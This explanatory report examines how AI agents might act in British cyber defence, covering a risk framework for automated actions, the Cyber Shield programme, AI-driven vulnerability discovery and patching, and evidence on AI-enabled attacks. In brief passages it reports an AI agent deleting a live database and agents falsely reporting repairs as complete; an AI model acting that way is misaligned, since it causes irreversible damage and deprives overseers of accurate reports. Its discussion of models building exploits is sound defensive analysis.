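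Summarising reports is the only action here that doesn't change any system. It still carries some risk, because the AI may leave out an important warning, and an analyst who reads only the summary won't notice.

A domain is an internet name, such as a company's web address. Blocking one affects every employee, but it cuts off only one destination, and the SOC can restore access in minutes. The rating depends heavily on the word "known". Criminals sometimes host malware on an ordinary file-sharing service, and an agent that blocked the whole service could cut staff off from their customers' documents.

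Isolating a laptop disconnects it from the network, usually leaving a link through which the SOC can reconnect it. If the agent is wrong, one employee loses part of a day's work. But a laptop that controls equipment in an operating theatre would be rated highly critical, so the agent needs an up-to-date list of machines it must not isolate.

Intruders want administrators' accounts because these can change other accounts and systems, so quickly disabling one that an intruder has taken over can prevent a lot of damage. Disabling one by mistake is also serious. It may stop programs that rely on the account, and if it is the only administrator's account, nobody will be able to switch it back on.

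An engineer can reverse a firewall change in seconds, but only after somebody notices the problem, which is why the change has a medium rating for recoverability. A failed VPN patch is harder to recover from because the device may not restart and an engineer may have to visit it. An agent could still do most of the work around the patch, including testing it on a copy of the system and watching for faults afterwards, while a person decides whether to install it.

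These ratings apply to the action the defender intends. An agent with permission to isolate a laptop may also be able to delete its files, just as the agent at PocketOS could delete a live database. In guidance from May 2026, the NCSC tells organisations never to give an agent unrestricted access to sensitive data or critical systems, according to Infosecurity Magazine. It is safer to give the agent a tool that takes a laptop's name and can only isolate that laptop.

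Some of these actions don't need an agent. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Signals Directorate, 2026), the longer document behind that guidance, which the Five Eyes agencies wrote together, advises organisations to consider other solutions for repetitive tasks. For example, a simple script can copy a trusted list of malicious domains into a filter every hour and will do nothing else.

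The last column of the table also simplifies the choice between a person and a machine. DIGIT reports that the NCSC's advice distinguishes three arrangements: people approve the agent's actions beforehand, people monitor the agent and can intervene, or nobody reviews what it does. Monitoring works well for isolating the laptop, because the agent can act immediately and an analyst can check the decision a few minutes later. It would not work for wiping the laptop, because the analyst would be too late to stop it.

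This is a reason to give recoverability more weight than the other factors. The May guidance similarly puts resilience and reversibility ahead of efficiency gains until standards and security tools improve, according to Information Security Buzz.

### When the factors conflict

Suppose attackers are exploiting a flaw in a company's VPN and the supplier has just released a patch. An agent could install the patch at once. Or it could switch the VPN off and call an engineer, who would test the patch and have the VPN running again within two hours. Either action would stop the attackers from using the flaw.

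The patch will probably disturb nobody, but there is a 5% chance that it takes the VPN down for eight hours. Switching off the VPN will disconnect everyone, but the effect is predictable and one command reverses it. The patch is therefore better on potency, while switching off is better on rollout confidence and recoverability.

If 400 people use the VPN between 9 a.m. and 5 p.m. and ten use it at night, the company loses these working hours:

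| Time of action | Switching off for two hours | Patching at once, on average | Patching at once, if it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 a.m. | 800 | 160 | 3,200 |
| 3 a.m. | 20 | 43 | 860 |

At 9 a.m. patching the VPN costs less on average than switching it off, but could cost four times as much. A company that could not survive a lost day might reasonably switch it off. At 3 a.m. switching it off is better both on average and in the worst case, provided the engineer can turn it back on without connecting through it.

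The two actions are the same at both times, so a company can't use a fixed list of safe actions to decide what AI may do alone. Its rule has to account for the time of day and who is working. A single score for each action would also hide the choice between a certain small loss and an unlikely large one, which the company's managers should make.

### How small risks add up

An agent that takes many low-risk actions can create a large risk. Say it blocks 500 domains a day, and each block has a 1 in 1,000 chance of cutting off something the company needs. The chance of at least one harmful block in a day is:

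1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 39%

Over five days it is 92%, so staff would find something broken in most weeks, even though each block is as safe as the table suggests and easy to reverse.

One action can also make another more dangerous. If a company has two administrator accounts, disabling one is recoverable because the other can restore it. Disabling both leaves nobody able to restore either. An agent that rechecks which accounts are active before each action would stop after disabling the first. But if two agents check at the same moment, see both accounts active, and each disable a different one, they would lock the company out.

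Limiting how many actions an agent can take reduces the damage from a repeated mistake. If an agent may isolate only five laptops an hour, a false alarm on 300 laptops disconnects five in the first hour. But if ransomware really is spreading through those laptops, the same limit stops the agent from isolating the rest in time. The sixth alert in an hour should go to someone with the authority to raise the limit, and the company has to keep such a person on duty at all hours.

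### Earlier low-regret methods

Before AI agents arrived, security teams had a simpler test of whether a response was low-regret, meaning that the defender would hardly regret it if the alert turned out to be false. The Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory in the United States developed a version of this test for automated responses to shared threat data. It favours automating a response when the benefit is high and the regret it might cause is low.

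For example, AI could act alone to block a domain flagged as malicious that nobody in the company has visited for a year. If the warning is wrong, probably nobody will notice the block. Under the threshold rule, a mistake that costs £1,000 is worth risking to prevent a £2 million loss even if only one alert in 2,000 is right.

The two methods would work well together. The older one counts the benefit of acting. Chismon's five factors leave that out, but they break regret into its causes, which suggests how to reduce it. For example, a team that finds an action too risky because of its scope can try it on ten machines first, and a team worried about recoverability can prepare a way to undo it.

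Low-regret methods were made for responses that engineers had written in advance. An agent that plans its own steps may choose a step that nobody has classified. Researchers were considering this problem before today's agents existed. CETaS's *Autonomous Cyber Defence* (2023), from a research centre at the Alan Turing Institute, recommended setting thresholds for authorising autonomous agents to act. CSET's *Autonomous Cyber Defense*, from a centre at Georgetown University, drew on interviews with experts inside and outside government about what such agents would need before anyone could use them in earnest. It found that the technology had advanced rapidly but many challenges remained.

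CSET focused on agents trained by reinforcement learning. In this research, such agents usually choose from a fixed list of actions, so an organisation can rate each one. Agents built on language models can write a new command for each situation, which makes them more useful but much harder to approve in advance, unless the organisation limits their tools.

### Proving that an action is low-risk

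Someone still has to supply the ratings, which may be wrong. Cloudflare's engineers presumably thought that switching off an internal testing tool was low-risk. According to ITPro, Chismon leaves open how to prove "deterministically" that an action is low-risk. A deterministic proof gives the same answer every time.

An AI model's confidence falls short of this. If a model is 98% sure that each of 200 network routes is unused, and its confidence is accurate, closing all 200 would break four connections on average.

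Proof would matter most for rollout confidence. If a defender knew for certain that blocking a connection could not break anything, the number of systems affected and how critical they were would hardly matter. This may be why both of Chismon's examples are about what happens when a defender closes something.

### What traffic logs can prove

His first example uses traffic logs to prove that an organisation knows every route clients use to connect. A route here is an address and a port, or numbered entrance, that accepts a particular kind of connection. A company could do this in four steps.

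1. It collects logs from every point where traffic enters its network.
2. An AI sorts the records by route, client and purpose.
3. Staff confirm that each route belongs to a known client and has an owner inside the company. They investigate any that don't.
4. The company compares the result with the list of open routes. Any open route that no client has used is a candidate for closing.

AI could save a lot of work in the second step, because a busy company may have millions of records under inconsistent names. An ordinary program could then check that every record matches a route on the confirmed list. If the logs are complete, passing this check proves that the company knows every route clients have used.

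It does not prove that the company knows every route they will use. If clients use a route at random, on average once every T days, the chance that a log covering t days contains no use of it is:

e^(−t/T)

The table gives the result for two lengths of log.

| Average use of the route | Chance that a 90-day log misses it | Chance that a one-year log misses it |
|---|---|---|
| Once a month | 5% | Almost zero |
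| Once a quarter | 37% | 2% |
| Once a year | 78% | 37% |
| Once in five years | 95% | 82% |

Some rare uses happen on a schedule. A log of a full year will always show a client that files a report every January. But a backup route for use when the main data centre fails may go unused for years, and if an agent closes it, people may not find out until the data centre fails and they need it.

A longer log doesn't solve the problem. Even if nobody has used a route in ten years, a client who signed a contract yesterday may need it tomorrow. Old records also describe clients and machines that no longer exist. Heavy traffic doesn't prove that a route is needed either, since its only user might be an intruder.

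Evidence about future use has to come from elsewhere, such as contracts, emergency plans and the settings of clients' software. The company could also require a credential for every connection and make each credential work on only one route. It could then check the list of valid credentials to see which routes clients are able to use, instead of guessing from their habits. However, introducing the credentials is itself a risky change to a live system.

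An easier option is to make mistakes quick to undo. An agent could close a route that looks unused, watch for attempts to connect, and reopen it automatically for any client on an approved list. The first attempt might fail, but the disruption would last seconds. Because this approach relies on quick recovery rather than proof that the route is unused, it is probably good enough for a shop's ordering system but not for an ambulance service.

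### What a program could ever do

The other example is whether AI could examine a system and its binaries to show exactly which network calls the system could ever make. Binaries are programs in the form that computers run, which is hard for people to read, and a network call is an attempt to communicate with another machine.

Take a program that prints labels in a hospital. An analyst, or an AI, would find each place in the program that can open a connection and trace where the destination comes from. There might be three such places:

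- The program fetches patients' names from a database whose address is written into the code. The destination is fixed.
- It sends labels to printers listed in a settings file. The possible destinations are whatever the file contains, so the defender also has to control who can edit the file.
- It asks the supplier's website for updates, and the reply tells it where to download them. The destination could be anywhere.

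The defender can write exact rules for the database and the printers. For the updates, the defender would need the supplier to promise which addresses it will use, or would have to install updates another way.

There is also a theoretical limit, because Rice's theorem, from the 1950s, implies that no method can determine exactly which connections every possible program could make. But a defender only needs a list that is certain to include every connection the program could make, even if it also includes some that never occur. The only drawback is that the firewall would leave a few unnecessary connections open.

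Running the program and recording its connections cannot produce such a list because, like the traffic log, the recording can miss a server that the program contacts only in rare cases, such as when a disk is full or on 29 February. An analysis of the code can find these cases because the instructions for them are in the program even if they have never run. Chismon's second question therefore looks more likely to have a conclusive answer than his first.

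Defenders would still need a reason to believe the AI's list, because agents in the experiments by Heldt and colleagues often reported repairs as complete when they weren't. The AI could produce a detailed argument that a simpler, conventional program can check line by line. A faulty argument would fail the check, so the AI's mistakes wouldn't deceive anybody.

Any proof would apply only to the version examined. When the supplier changed the program, the defender would have to repeat the analysis before allowing the new version to run, which could delay an urgent patch.

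The benefit could be large, though. If attackers took over the label printer's program, they could make it attempt connections that its normal code never would, such as one to a computer they control. The firewall would block any connection to an address not on the list. The attackers could still use the program to attack the database and the printers, which it is allowed to reach.

Chismon also promised in the post to publish a fuller set of research questions, an "AI for Cyber Defence" problem book. In October 2026 the NCSC announced a new AI chapter in its existing research problem book. This is probably the promised document in a slightly different form, since the subject and timing fit. Publishing such lists is an established way to direct research in British defence. The engineering firm Frazer-Nash worked on a four-year military programme in autonomous cyber defence, and its *ARCD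 Newsletter* (2025) mentions AI projects funded in response to periodic problem books.

### Cyber Shield

The British government's main attempt to put these ideas into practice is Cyber Shield. Dan Jarvis, the security minister, announced plans for it in April 2026, and in May Anne Keast-Butler, the director of GCHQ, said the agency had developed a blueprint. According to Computer Weekly's *National cyber shield could be ready in five years*, the government intended to have Cyber Shield running within five years, with agents identifying threats to energy, water, healthcare, transport and finance.

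The NCSC gave more detail in a 7 July post by Peter Haigh and a colleague named only as "Harry G." The post described agents that would "run national-level operations on behalf of the country", as quoted in The Stack's *The UK wants AI agents running “national-level” cyber ops*. "Red" agents would probe systems for weaknesses and "blue" agents would defend them in real time. The Record's *Britain plans to build autonomous AI 'Cyber Shield' to defend nation* adds that the organisations that own the systems would control the agents working on them. This matters for accountability because a hospital or water company, for example, would keep some power to refuse.

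The plan's six core functions range from automated scanning of British networks, which already exists in part, to fully autonomous repair of vulnerabilities, which does not exist. The NCSC acknowledged that some of these functions need significant research progress. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Touts National Scale, AI-Powered “Cyber Shield” for Defense* lists reliable and explainable AI first among the programme's requirements.

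The order of work largely matches Chismon's framework. According to Conventus Law's *UK National Cyber Security Centre calls for input*, the agents would first find vulnerabilities and threats, and only later move towards automated repair. Scanning can occasionally crash a fragile machine, but it generally changes much less than a repair does. The NCSC plans to begin testing with network defenders in government and critical sectors before trying to turn the results into commercial products.

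In the autumn, HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) allocated £60 million to Cyber Shield, including a £25 million challenge fund for British AI and security companies. The Treasury will also pay for "scoping" a regulatory sandbox, where companies can try out a product under a regulator's supervision. This could produce evidence about which automated actions are safe on real systems, but so far the government has committed only to working out what a sandbox would involve.

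Professional Security's *Budget comments* (2026) describes the £60 million as funding for the first phase. It is a modest sum for a national system. The 2025 attack on the carmaker Jaguar Land Rover cost the economy an estimated £1.5 billion, according to Computer Weekly, and £60 million is 4% of that. A separate centre, which will also use AI, is to receive £70 million to find vulnerabilities across the economy.

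By November, Cyber Shield was a five-year programme run jointly with the Department for Culture, Media and Sport, according to techUK's *NCSC Annual Review*. techUK, whose members include companies that might build the agents, was still asking how those companies could take part. The programme had money and a division of labour between the NCSC and industry, but there was no public sign of an agent repairing live systems under it.

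Jacob Krell complained in July that Cyber Shield had "No timeline, no budget", SecurityBrief UK reported. The autumn announcements address much of that complaint. He would also have liked the government to announce, alongside Cyber Shield, funded plans to fix basic weaknesses that the National Audit Office had identified eighteen months earlier. The autumn announcements do less to address that objection.

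Other critics doubted the pace. CPO Magazine wrote that current agents could already detect vulnerabilities and threats, but automatic containment of a breach was a much longer-term goal. James Mackay of the training company MetaCompliance welcomed the funding in October but told Professional Security that nobody yet knew when the tools would arrive or how far they would act without human oversight. Chismon's framework is supposed to help settle the second question.

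Rik Ferguson of Forescout, who called Cyber Shield "directionally right", expected AI to be most useful for improving visibility, sorting alerts and intervening early, but warned that it cannot make up for unpatched systems or for organisations not knowing what equipment they have. The Government Cyber Action Plan of January 2026 put legacy technology at around 28% of the government's systems, according to techUK. Old systems tend to score badly for rollout confidence and recoverability, because few people remember how they work and there may be no spare copy on which to test a change. They may therefore be among the last systems that an agent can safely repair alone, even though they are often the ones that most need protection.

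## What advantages AI gives defenders

Defenders can do much of their security work without touching live systems, and Chismon's reasons for holding agents back hardly apply to that work. They can read their own source code and test software before its release. A software maker can write one fix for all its customers, and some makers have had access to the strongest AI models before attackers could get them. The argument that AI will help defenders more than attackers depends mainly on these advantages.

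### Reading one's own code

An attacker usually sees only the parts of a company's systems that can be reached from the internet. The company can give an AI model access to everything, including its source code (the form of a program that people write and read) and network layout.

The Government Cyber Coordination Centre's *When AI Leaves the Lab* describes a month in which teams from nine British government organisations scanned code with frontier models. The centre is a partnership between the NCSC and the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. The teams reported 407 weaknesses and spent £13,000 on using the models, about £32 per weakness. The organisations fixed all the critical ones and found no evidence that anyone had exploited any of the 407. One flaw would have let an outsider run code on a machine that supports an important digital service.

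The £32 leaves out staff time, which may well have cost more. One team put its code through six AI stages, each used to challenge the results of the one before, and then had a person check every line. The total number of weaknesses includes some that the organisations already knew about and had guarded against in other ways.

The experiment is weak evidence that private access to code helps defenders, because the government had already published the code and attackers could have scanned it too. Unlike an attacker, the teams had permission to fix the flaws and colleagues who knew which services mattered. The centre plans to extend the scans to unpublished code.

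Many organisations also understand their own systems poorly. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Immediate Action to Boost Resilience as Uncertainty Persist*, Paul Chichester, the NCSC's director of operations, asked an audience in June 2026 how many people understood all their technology, from applications to hardware. He said that some code now lasts only weeks or months. A network map may therefore be wrong within two months, though AI could help to update it more often.

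Chichester was hopeful about AI's uses in defence. Witts (2026), in *Frontier AI Models Are An Opportunity For Security Teams To “Get Ahead”*, reports that he said the government was using frontier models to find vulnerabilities that would previously have taken "weeks or months" to discover. He also pointed out that attackers can't do much with a frontier model against a system they can't reach. Defenders decide what to expose to the internet, and they can expose less without using AI.

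### Testing before release

Chismon acknowledges that defenders can use attackers' methods for penetration testing and vulnerability research at little risk to the business. If an AI agent breaks a program that nobody is using yet, the developers lose some time and run the test again.

The best-known results of this kind come from Project Glasswing, a programme through which Anthropic gave about 50 organisations early access to Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. According to Anthropic's May progress report, *Project Glasswing* (2026), these partners found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity vulnerabilities in about a month. Cloudflare found 2,000 bugs in its most important systems, 400 of them high or critical. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox 150, more than ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with an older Claude model.

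Companies can also repair their own code quickly. In the three weeks after Anthropic launched Claude Security, a scanning product for businesses, its customers used a publicly available model to patch over 2,100 vulnerabilities.

These are Anthropic's own figures, and the company sells the models. The 10,000 figure covers vulnerabilities that partners found, and Anthropic does not say how many of them the partners have fixed. The Firefox result is more useful because it counts repairs.

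Tests before release can't catch everything that goes wrong afterwards. A customer may leave a default password in place or publish a credential by accident, and many attackers look for these mistakes. The customer also has to install the improved program on a live system, which raises the difficulties Chismon described.

### Early access to the strongest models

Glasswing was meant to give defenders a head start. In *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2 June 2026), Anthropic announced that it was extending access to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, mainly providers of critical infrastructure and makers of software that many others rely on. A hospital without access to the model can still benefit if the company that makes its software has access.

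Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) describes a further step in August, which lets businesses scan their code with a newer model, Claude Mythos 5, through Claude Security. They receive a list of flaws and suggested patches but cannot give the model other instructions, which makes it harder for criminals to misuse. A person has to approve every patch.

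The head start may be short. In June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have comparable models within six to 12 months, or between December 2026 and June 2027. It warned that some might release them without safeguards against misuse.

The head start is also less useful if weaker models can find many of the same flaws. The Government Cyber Coordination Centre concluded that, in a well-designed process, many frontier and near-frontier models scan code about equally well. Bruce Schneier denies in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* that Mythos is better than other models at finding vulnerabilities. Epoch AI's review found that Mythos Preview improved most clearly at building exploits. If these assessments are right, attackers could already search for many of these flaws with existing models, and early access mainly helped defenders confirm which flaws were dangerous.

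Defenders who rely on early access also depend on the company that grants it. In *AI-Enabled Vulnerability Discovery Is Reshaping National Cyber Defence*, a commentary for the British defence think tank RUSI, Aybars Tuncdogan warns that export controls and a supplier's prices and safety rules could affect access. He recommends that Britain use the best foreign tools for work that is not too sensitive and develop its own for the rest.

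### Fixing a flaw at its source

A software maker that fixes a flaw protects every user who installs the update, while an attacker has to break into each victim separately. Defenders had this advantage before AI, but AI has greatly increased the number of flaws that makers can find and fix.

Microsoft releases most of its fixes on one day each month, known as Patch Tuesday. It fixed 492 vulnerabilities in 2016 and 1,139 in 2025, according to TechRadar's *Microsoft September 2026 Patch Tuesday fixes nearly a thousand flaws* (2026). Krebs on Security's *Microsoft Fixes Nearly 1,100 Security Vulnerabilities* (2026) reports that the total for 2026 had passed 5,100 by November. Microsoft attributes much of the increase to AI. The table also includes July figures from Krebs on Security's *Microsoft Patches a Record 570 Security Flaws* (2026) and October figures from Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft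 Breaks Patch Tuesday Record Again with 1400+ CVEs* (2026).

| Release in 2026 | Vulnerabilities fixed | Known to be under attack already |
|---|---|---|
| July | At least 570 | 2 |
| September | 974 | 2 |
| October | 1,411 | 1 |
| November | 1,093 | 1 |

Attackers were known to be using only six of the roughly 4,000 vulnerabilities in these four releases when the patches came out. Some attacks may have gone unnoticed, but Microsoft appears to be finding most of its flaws before criminals use them. Other software makers have sped up too. Adobe now publishes security fixes twice a month, and several browser makers have moved to a release every two weeks.

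The number of patches doesn't show how safe the software has become unless the total number of flaws is known. Fixing 5,000 flaws would remove most of them if there were 6,000, but only 5% if there were 100,000, and nobody knows which case is closer to Microsoft's.

### What a patch gives attackers

A patch protects only the people who install it, and installing so many patches is a burden. Infosecurity Magazine cites research by the security company Socura in which 22% of British heads of information security said they had called in sick or booked a holiday to avoid Patch Tuesday. Some devices are also too old to run the latest version of their software.

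Publishing a patch can put users who are slow to install it in more danger, because attackers can compare the old program with the new one to find the flaw. AI makes this quicker. Satnam Narang of the security company Tenable told Krebs on Security that Anthropic's researchers had tested Mythos Preview on 14 known flaws that Microsoft thought attackers were unlikely, or less likely, to exploit. The model produced working demonstrations for 13 of them. Narang concluded that Microsoft had assumed human attackers when it rated the flaws.

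Real attackers can be fast as well. Sophos' *AI Security 2026* (2026) describes one flaw that attackers exploited within 24 hours of someone publishing a demonstration, and another that they exploited within 36 hours. Two cases don't establish a trend, and fast attacks need not involve AI. Still, if a company tests patches for a month before installing them, attackers may be ready long before it is.

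An invented example shows what this means for the balance. Suppose that 1,000 organisations use a program with an unknown flaw, and that attackers have a 10% chance of discovering it each year. If nobody fixes it, the expected number of organisations exposed to a working exploit is:

- 100 within one year (10% of 1,000)
- 190 within two years
- 271 within three years

Suppose the maker publishes a patch, attackers build an exploit from it in a day, and 200 organisations take a month to install it. Those 200 are exposed almost at once, which is worse than having no patch in the first two years but better in the third. If AI gives attackers a 40% chance each year of finding the flaw on their own, 400 organisations would be exposed in the first year without a patch, so patching is better from the start. Counting how long exposure lasts also favours patching, because the 200 are exposed for only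 a month.

Attackers use very few of the flaws that exist, which helps defenders choose what to patch first. Chris Goettl of the software company Ivanti told Krebs on Security that the public catalogue of vulnerabilities had gained about 95,000 entries in 2026. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency had added only 217 to its list of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to have exploited. That is about one for every 440 new catalogue entries, though the list leaves out attacks nobody has reported.

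Goettl said that roughly four in ten of the year's exploited flaws were in products such as operating systems and browsers, where continuous patching can close them quickly. Another 44% were in IT management tools and in edge devices, which connect a company's network to the internet. VPN equipment, which Chismon used as his example of a patch gone wrong, is a common kind of edge device. So a large share of exploited flaws are in equipment that defenders have good reason to patch carefully.

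### Finding faster than fixing

Besides working with its partners, Anthropic scans open-source software, which anyone may read and use. Volunteers maintain much of it. Anthropic (2026) gave these totals on its public dashboard for 2 November.

| Stage | Vulnerabilities |
|---|---|
| Candidates that Claude models found | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real by those firms | 6,009 |
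| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Patched | 629 |

Maintainers had patched about 12% of the vulnerabilities reported to them and under 2% of all candidates. The fourth row includes 3,225 reports that Anthropic sent without outside review, some because maintainers had asked for everything.

Critics have used a much lower number. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, reported that only 217 vulnerabilities had been fixed after seven months. The figure comes from VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), in which the researcher Patrick Garrity counted the entries marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger. It is probably a large undercount, because the dashboard reports 629 patches and Garrity traced 442 entries in the public catalogue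 to Anthropic. It also leaves out repairs that partners such as Mozilla made to their own software.

Garrity (2026) had already complained about this discrepancy in September, in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, when the ledger showed 202 fixes and the dashboard showed 421. By November the ledger's count had risen by 15 and the dashboard's by 208. Over the same two months, Claude models added 11,813 candidates, or 57 for every new patch on the dashboard. Garrity is right that the gap between candidates and fixes is growing, by either count.

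Many of the candidate flaws are less serious than they look. Of the flaws that both Claude and the maintainers rated, Claude rated 91.5% as high or critical and the maintainers only 51.3%. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains curl, received 45 reports from Anthropic and had assessed 25 of them by early November. He judged that 19 were not vulnerabilities and six were low severity.

Those results may be compatible with Anthropic's claim that 94.2% of the findings that outside firms reviewed were real, because that rate doesn't cover unreviewed reports. It also counts a flaw as real even if someone else has already reported it or the maintainer sees no need to fix it. Maintainers care more narrowly about whether a report describes a new problem worth fixing.

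Garrity also found that attackers had exploited only two of the 442 catalogued vulnerabilities, and took this as a sign that Anthropic had exaggerated the danger. It could equally mean that people fixed the flaws before attackers exploited them, which was the project's aim.

Defenders are short of people to check and fix the flaws that AI finds. In May, Anthropic said that a serious flaw took two weeks to patch on average, and that some maintainers had asked it to send reports more slowly. In October it released a tool that lets maintainers request a scan and sort the results themselves. Poireault reports Garrity's objection that this moves the work onto the volunteers Glasswing had promised to help. The AI agents used by the government's teams also produced findings far faster than people could check them.

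An unfixed flaw on Anthropic's list is no more dangerous than it was before Claude found it, as long as the details stay secret. It becomes more dangerous when attackers have models that can find the same flaw. Anthropic's May report acknowledged this when it described an interim period of new risks, in which people find vulnerabilities quickly but patch them slowly.

### Whether the flaws could run out

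In Garfinkel and Dafoe's model, heavy investment by both sides ends up favouring the defender. The model assumes that software contains a fixed number of flaws, so defenders could eventually remove them all. Mozilla has also argued that AI could end the era of zero-day vulnerabilities, according to HotHardware's *Anthropic Project Glasswing Targets Safer AI Agents Before They Go Rogue*. But developers keep adding code, which can introduce new flaws, and AI helps them write it faster.

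A simple calculation shows what follows. Suppose that new code adds *a* flaws a month and that defenders find and fix a share *r* of the existing flaws each month. The number of flaws, S, stops changing when the two are equal:

r × S = a, so S = a / r

On average a flaw then survives for 1/r months. With invented figures:

| Situation | New flaws a month | Share fixed each month | Number of flaws in the long run | Average life of a flaw |
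|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 10 | 5% | 200 | 20 months |
| AI doubles the share fixed | 10 | 10% | 100 | 10 months |
| AI also doubles the amount of new code | 20 | 10% | 200 | 10 months |
| AI also catches half the new flaws before release | 10 | 10% | 100 | 10 months |

The flaws don't run out in any of these cases, but defenders still gain. In the third row there are as many flaws as without AI, but each lasts half as long. This hurts attackers who collect exploits for later use. Tuncdogan cites research by RAND, an American think tank, which found that a zero-day exploit historically stayed useful for an average of 6.9 years after discovery. If AI cut that to one year, a spy agency would have to replace its collection about seven times as often.

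The last row depends on developers checking AI-written code before they release it. CyberScoop reports that Anthropic expects AI to scan a significant share of the world's code soon, and suggests that scanners inside coding tools could reduce flaws in AI-written programs. Flaws could instead increase if people who can't read code use AI to write programs and ignore the scanners' warnings.

Defenders can estimate how many flaws remain in a program from the overlap between searches. If one team finds 100 flaws, another independently finds 80, and 40 are the same, the program probably contains about 200 (100 × 80 / 40). Duplicates in Anthropic's ledger rose from two in September to about 1,650 in November, which might mean that searchers are starting to run out of flaws to find in popular projects. But AI models may all find the same easy flaws and miss the same hard ones, which would make the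 estimate too low.

Defenders could do better by removing whole types of flaw. Some of Anthropic's partners could use its models to rewrite old programs in memory-safe languages, which prevent many common memory errors. New code in these languages would also add fewer flaws of that type, however much of it AI wrote. But replacing an old program is a large change to a live system, so it would take a lot of testing.

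### What other NCSC officials expect

Several of Chismon's colleagues have sounded more hopeful than he did. Ollie Whitehouse, the NCSC's chief technology officer, predicted in October 2025 that the transition would be painful but that things would be better afterwards. Richard Horne gave his qualified "net positive" for frontier AI in defence in April 2026. Professional Security's *RUSI Annual Security Lecture 2026, comment* (2026) reports that Horne told RUSI in his 2026 lecture that breaches were inevitable but catastrophic harm was not, and that "we can and will prevail" if the country recognised the urgency.

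The agency has also worked with the AI Security Institute on a post about AI in defence. AISI's *Harnessing frontier AI for cyber defence* says the post explains how organisations can "retain a defender advantage" as AI improves, which implies that defenders are ahead now. By contrast, ITPro's *The NCSC wants to build an AI-powered 'Cyber Shield'* quotes the agency as saying in July that frontier AI had "the potential to shift the balance in favour of attackers". The two statements are compatible if defenders have an advantage they could lose, but they give quite different impressions.

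Horne has also given warnings. In November, NCSC's *Cyber chief* (2026) said that the UK faced AI-powered attacks on its critical infrastructure within two years. Since Horne has made both optimistic and pessimistic statements, the difference between them doesn't reflect a split between optimists and pessimists within the agency.

The officials differ mostly because they had different periods and kinds of AI use in mind. Whitehouse was describing a whole transition, including its end. Horne's "net positive" covers every use of AI in defence, including finding flaws before release. Chismon was writing about agents that act on live systems and gave no date by which defence would catch up, so he could agree with both of them.

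Tuncdogan and Chismon may still disagree about how the transition ends. Tuncdogan expects the danger to pass largely because defenders will adopt the new tools, as they did when easy-to-use hacking tools spread in the 2000s. That is a good precedent for finding flaws but a poorer one for repairing live systems, because Chismon thinks defenders first need research to show which automated changes are safe.

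In the example of the 1,000 organisations, one patch exposes the 200 slow ones for a month, and then they are safe from that flaw. But if makers publish a patch for another such flaw every month, the same 200 are always exposed to at least one, and the painful part of the transition doesn't end for them until they can install patches faster.

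## Whether AI-enabled attacks have grown

Chismon predicted in September 2026 that the threat from AI-enabled attacks would grow and that agentic defence might not keep up. By early December the NCSC was reporting more such attacks, and the European Commission and the British government had each confirmed an AI-enabled attack on their own systems. There is much better evidence of what AI can do in tests than of how much harm attackers have done with it.

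### What would count as growth

Four different things could grow, and each needs its own evidence.

| What could grow | Where the evidence comes from | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | Tests on simulated networks | Often nobody is defending the network |
| Attempted attacks | Logs, and counts of attackers' servers | Attackers may have changed tools without attacking more |
| Successful attacks | Confirmed breaches | Some victims never notice, and others never report |
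| Harm | Lost money, stopped services, stolen data | One very large attack can dominate a year |

The number of AI-enabled attacks can rise just because attackers change tools, which is a particular problem at the moment. If a gang that attacks 100 companies a month by hand switches to AI agents and still attacks 100 a month, AI-enabled attacks rise from zero to 100 a month. But companies are in no more danger than before unless the agents are better at attacking.

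In the year to August 2026, the NCSC's Early Warning service told 8,500 organisations that they might have been compromised, ITPro reports. Enrolment rose by 52%, according to techUK, so the NCSC would probably have sent more warnings even if attacks had not increased.

### Why AI's part is hard to establish

A victim usually sees only what reached its own systems, such as login attempts and commands. A login attempt looks much the same whether a person, a simple script or an AI agent sent it. Investigators can be more confident about which it was if they find the attackers' server or recognise the traces of a particular tool.

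The attack on Britain's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), which pays state pensions and most working-age benefits, shows how hard it is to establish whether an attack used AI. On 30 November the prime minister, Andy Burnham, told a parliamentary committee that the speed and nature of the activity indicated AI tools, but later in the same answer he said the government was confirming this. Martin's *Cyberattack on British government was AI-enabled, Prime Minister says* (2026) notes that other government statements that day were more cautious, and that Burnham did not say whether AI had helped human hackers or carried out the attack itself. The government has not said which agency made the assessment, and International Business Times UK's *DWP Cyber Attack Raises AI Threat Fears* (2026) warns readers not to mistake the assessment for a finished forensic finding.

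Speed is weak evidence on its own, because ordinary programs are fast too. Suppose that 10% of attacks use AI agents and that 80% of those look unusually fast. Suppose also that 20% of the other attacks look fast, because they use scripts. The share of fast attacks that involve AI is then:

(0.1 × 0.8) / (0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.2) ≈ 31%

If half of all attacks used AI, the answer would be 80%. So the same observation is much more convincing to an investigator who already believes AI attacks are common.

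Publicity can also distort the record. Marcus Hutchins recalls in his MalwareTech essay that news sites and security companies spent weeks covering PromptLock, "the first AI-powered ransomware". It turned out to be a New York University research project that nobody had used in an attack.

### The AI Security Institute's tests

The AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for practising attacks. One range, The Last Ones, simulates a 32-step attack on a company with about 20 machines. AISI thinks a human expert would need roughly 20 hours to finish it, according to The Decoder's *open weight models now match frontier cyber performance*. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete it. A later version did better and was also the first to complete another range, Cooling Tower. Both networks were small, and AISI acknowledged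 that its ranges at the time had no active defenders, no defensive tools and no penalty for setting off alerts.

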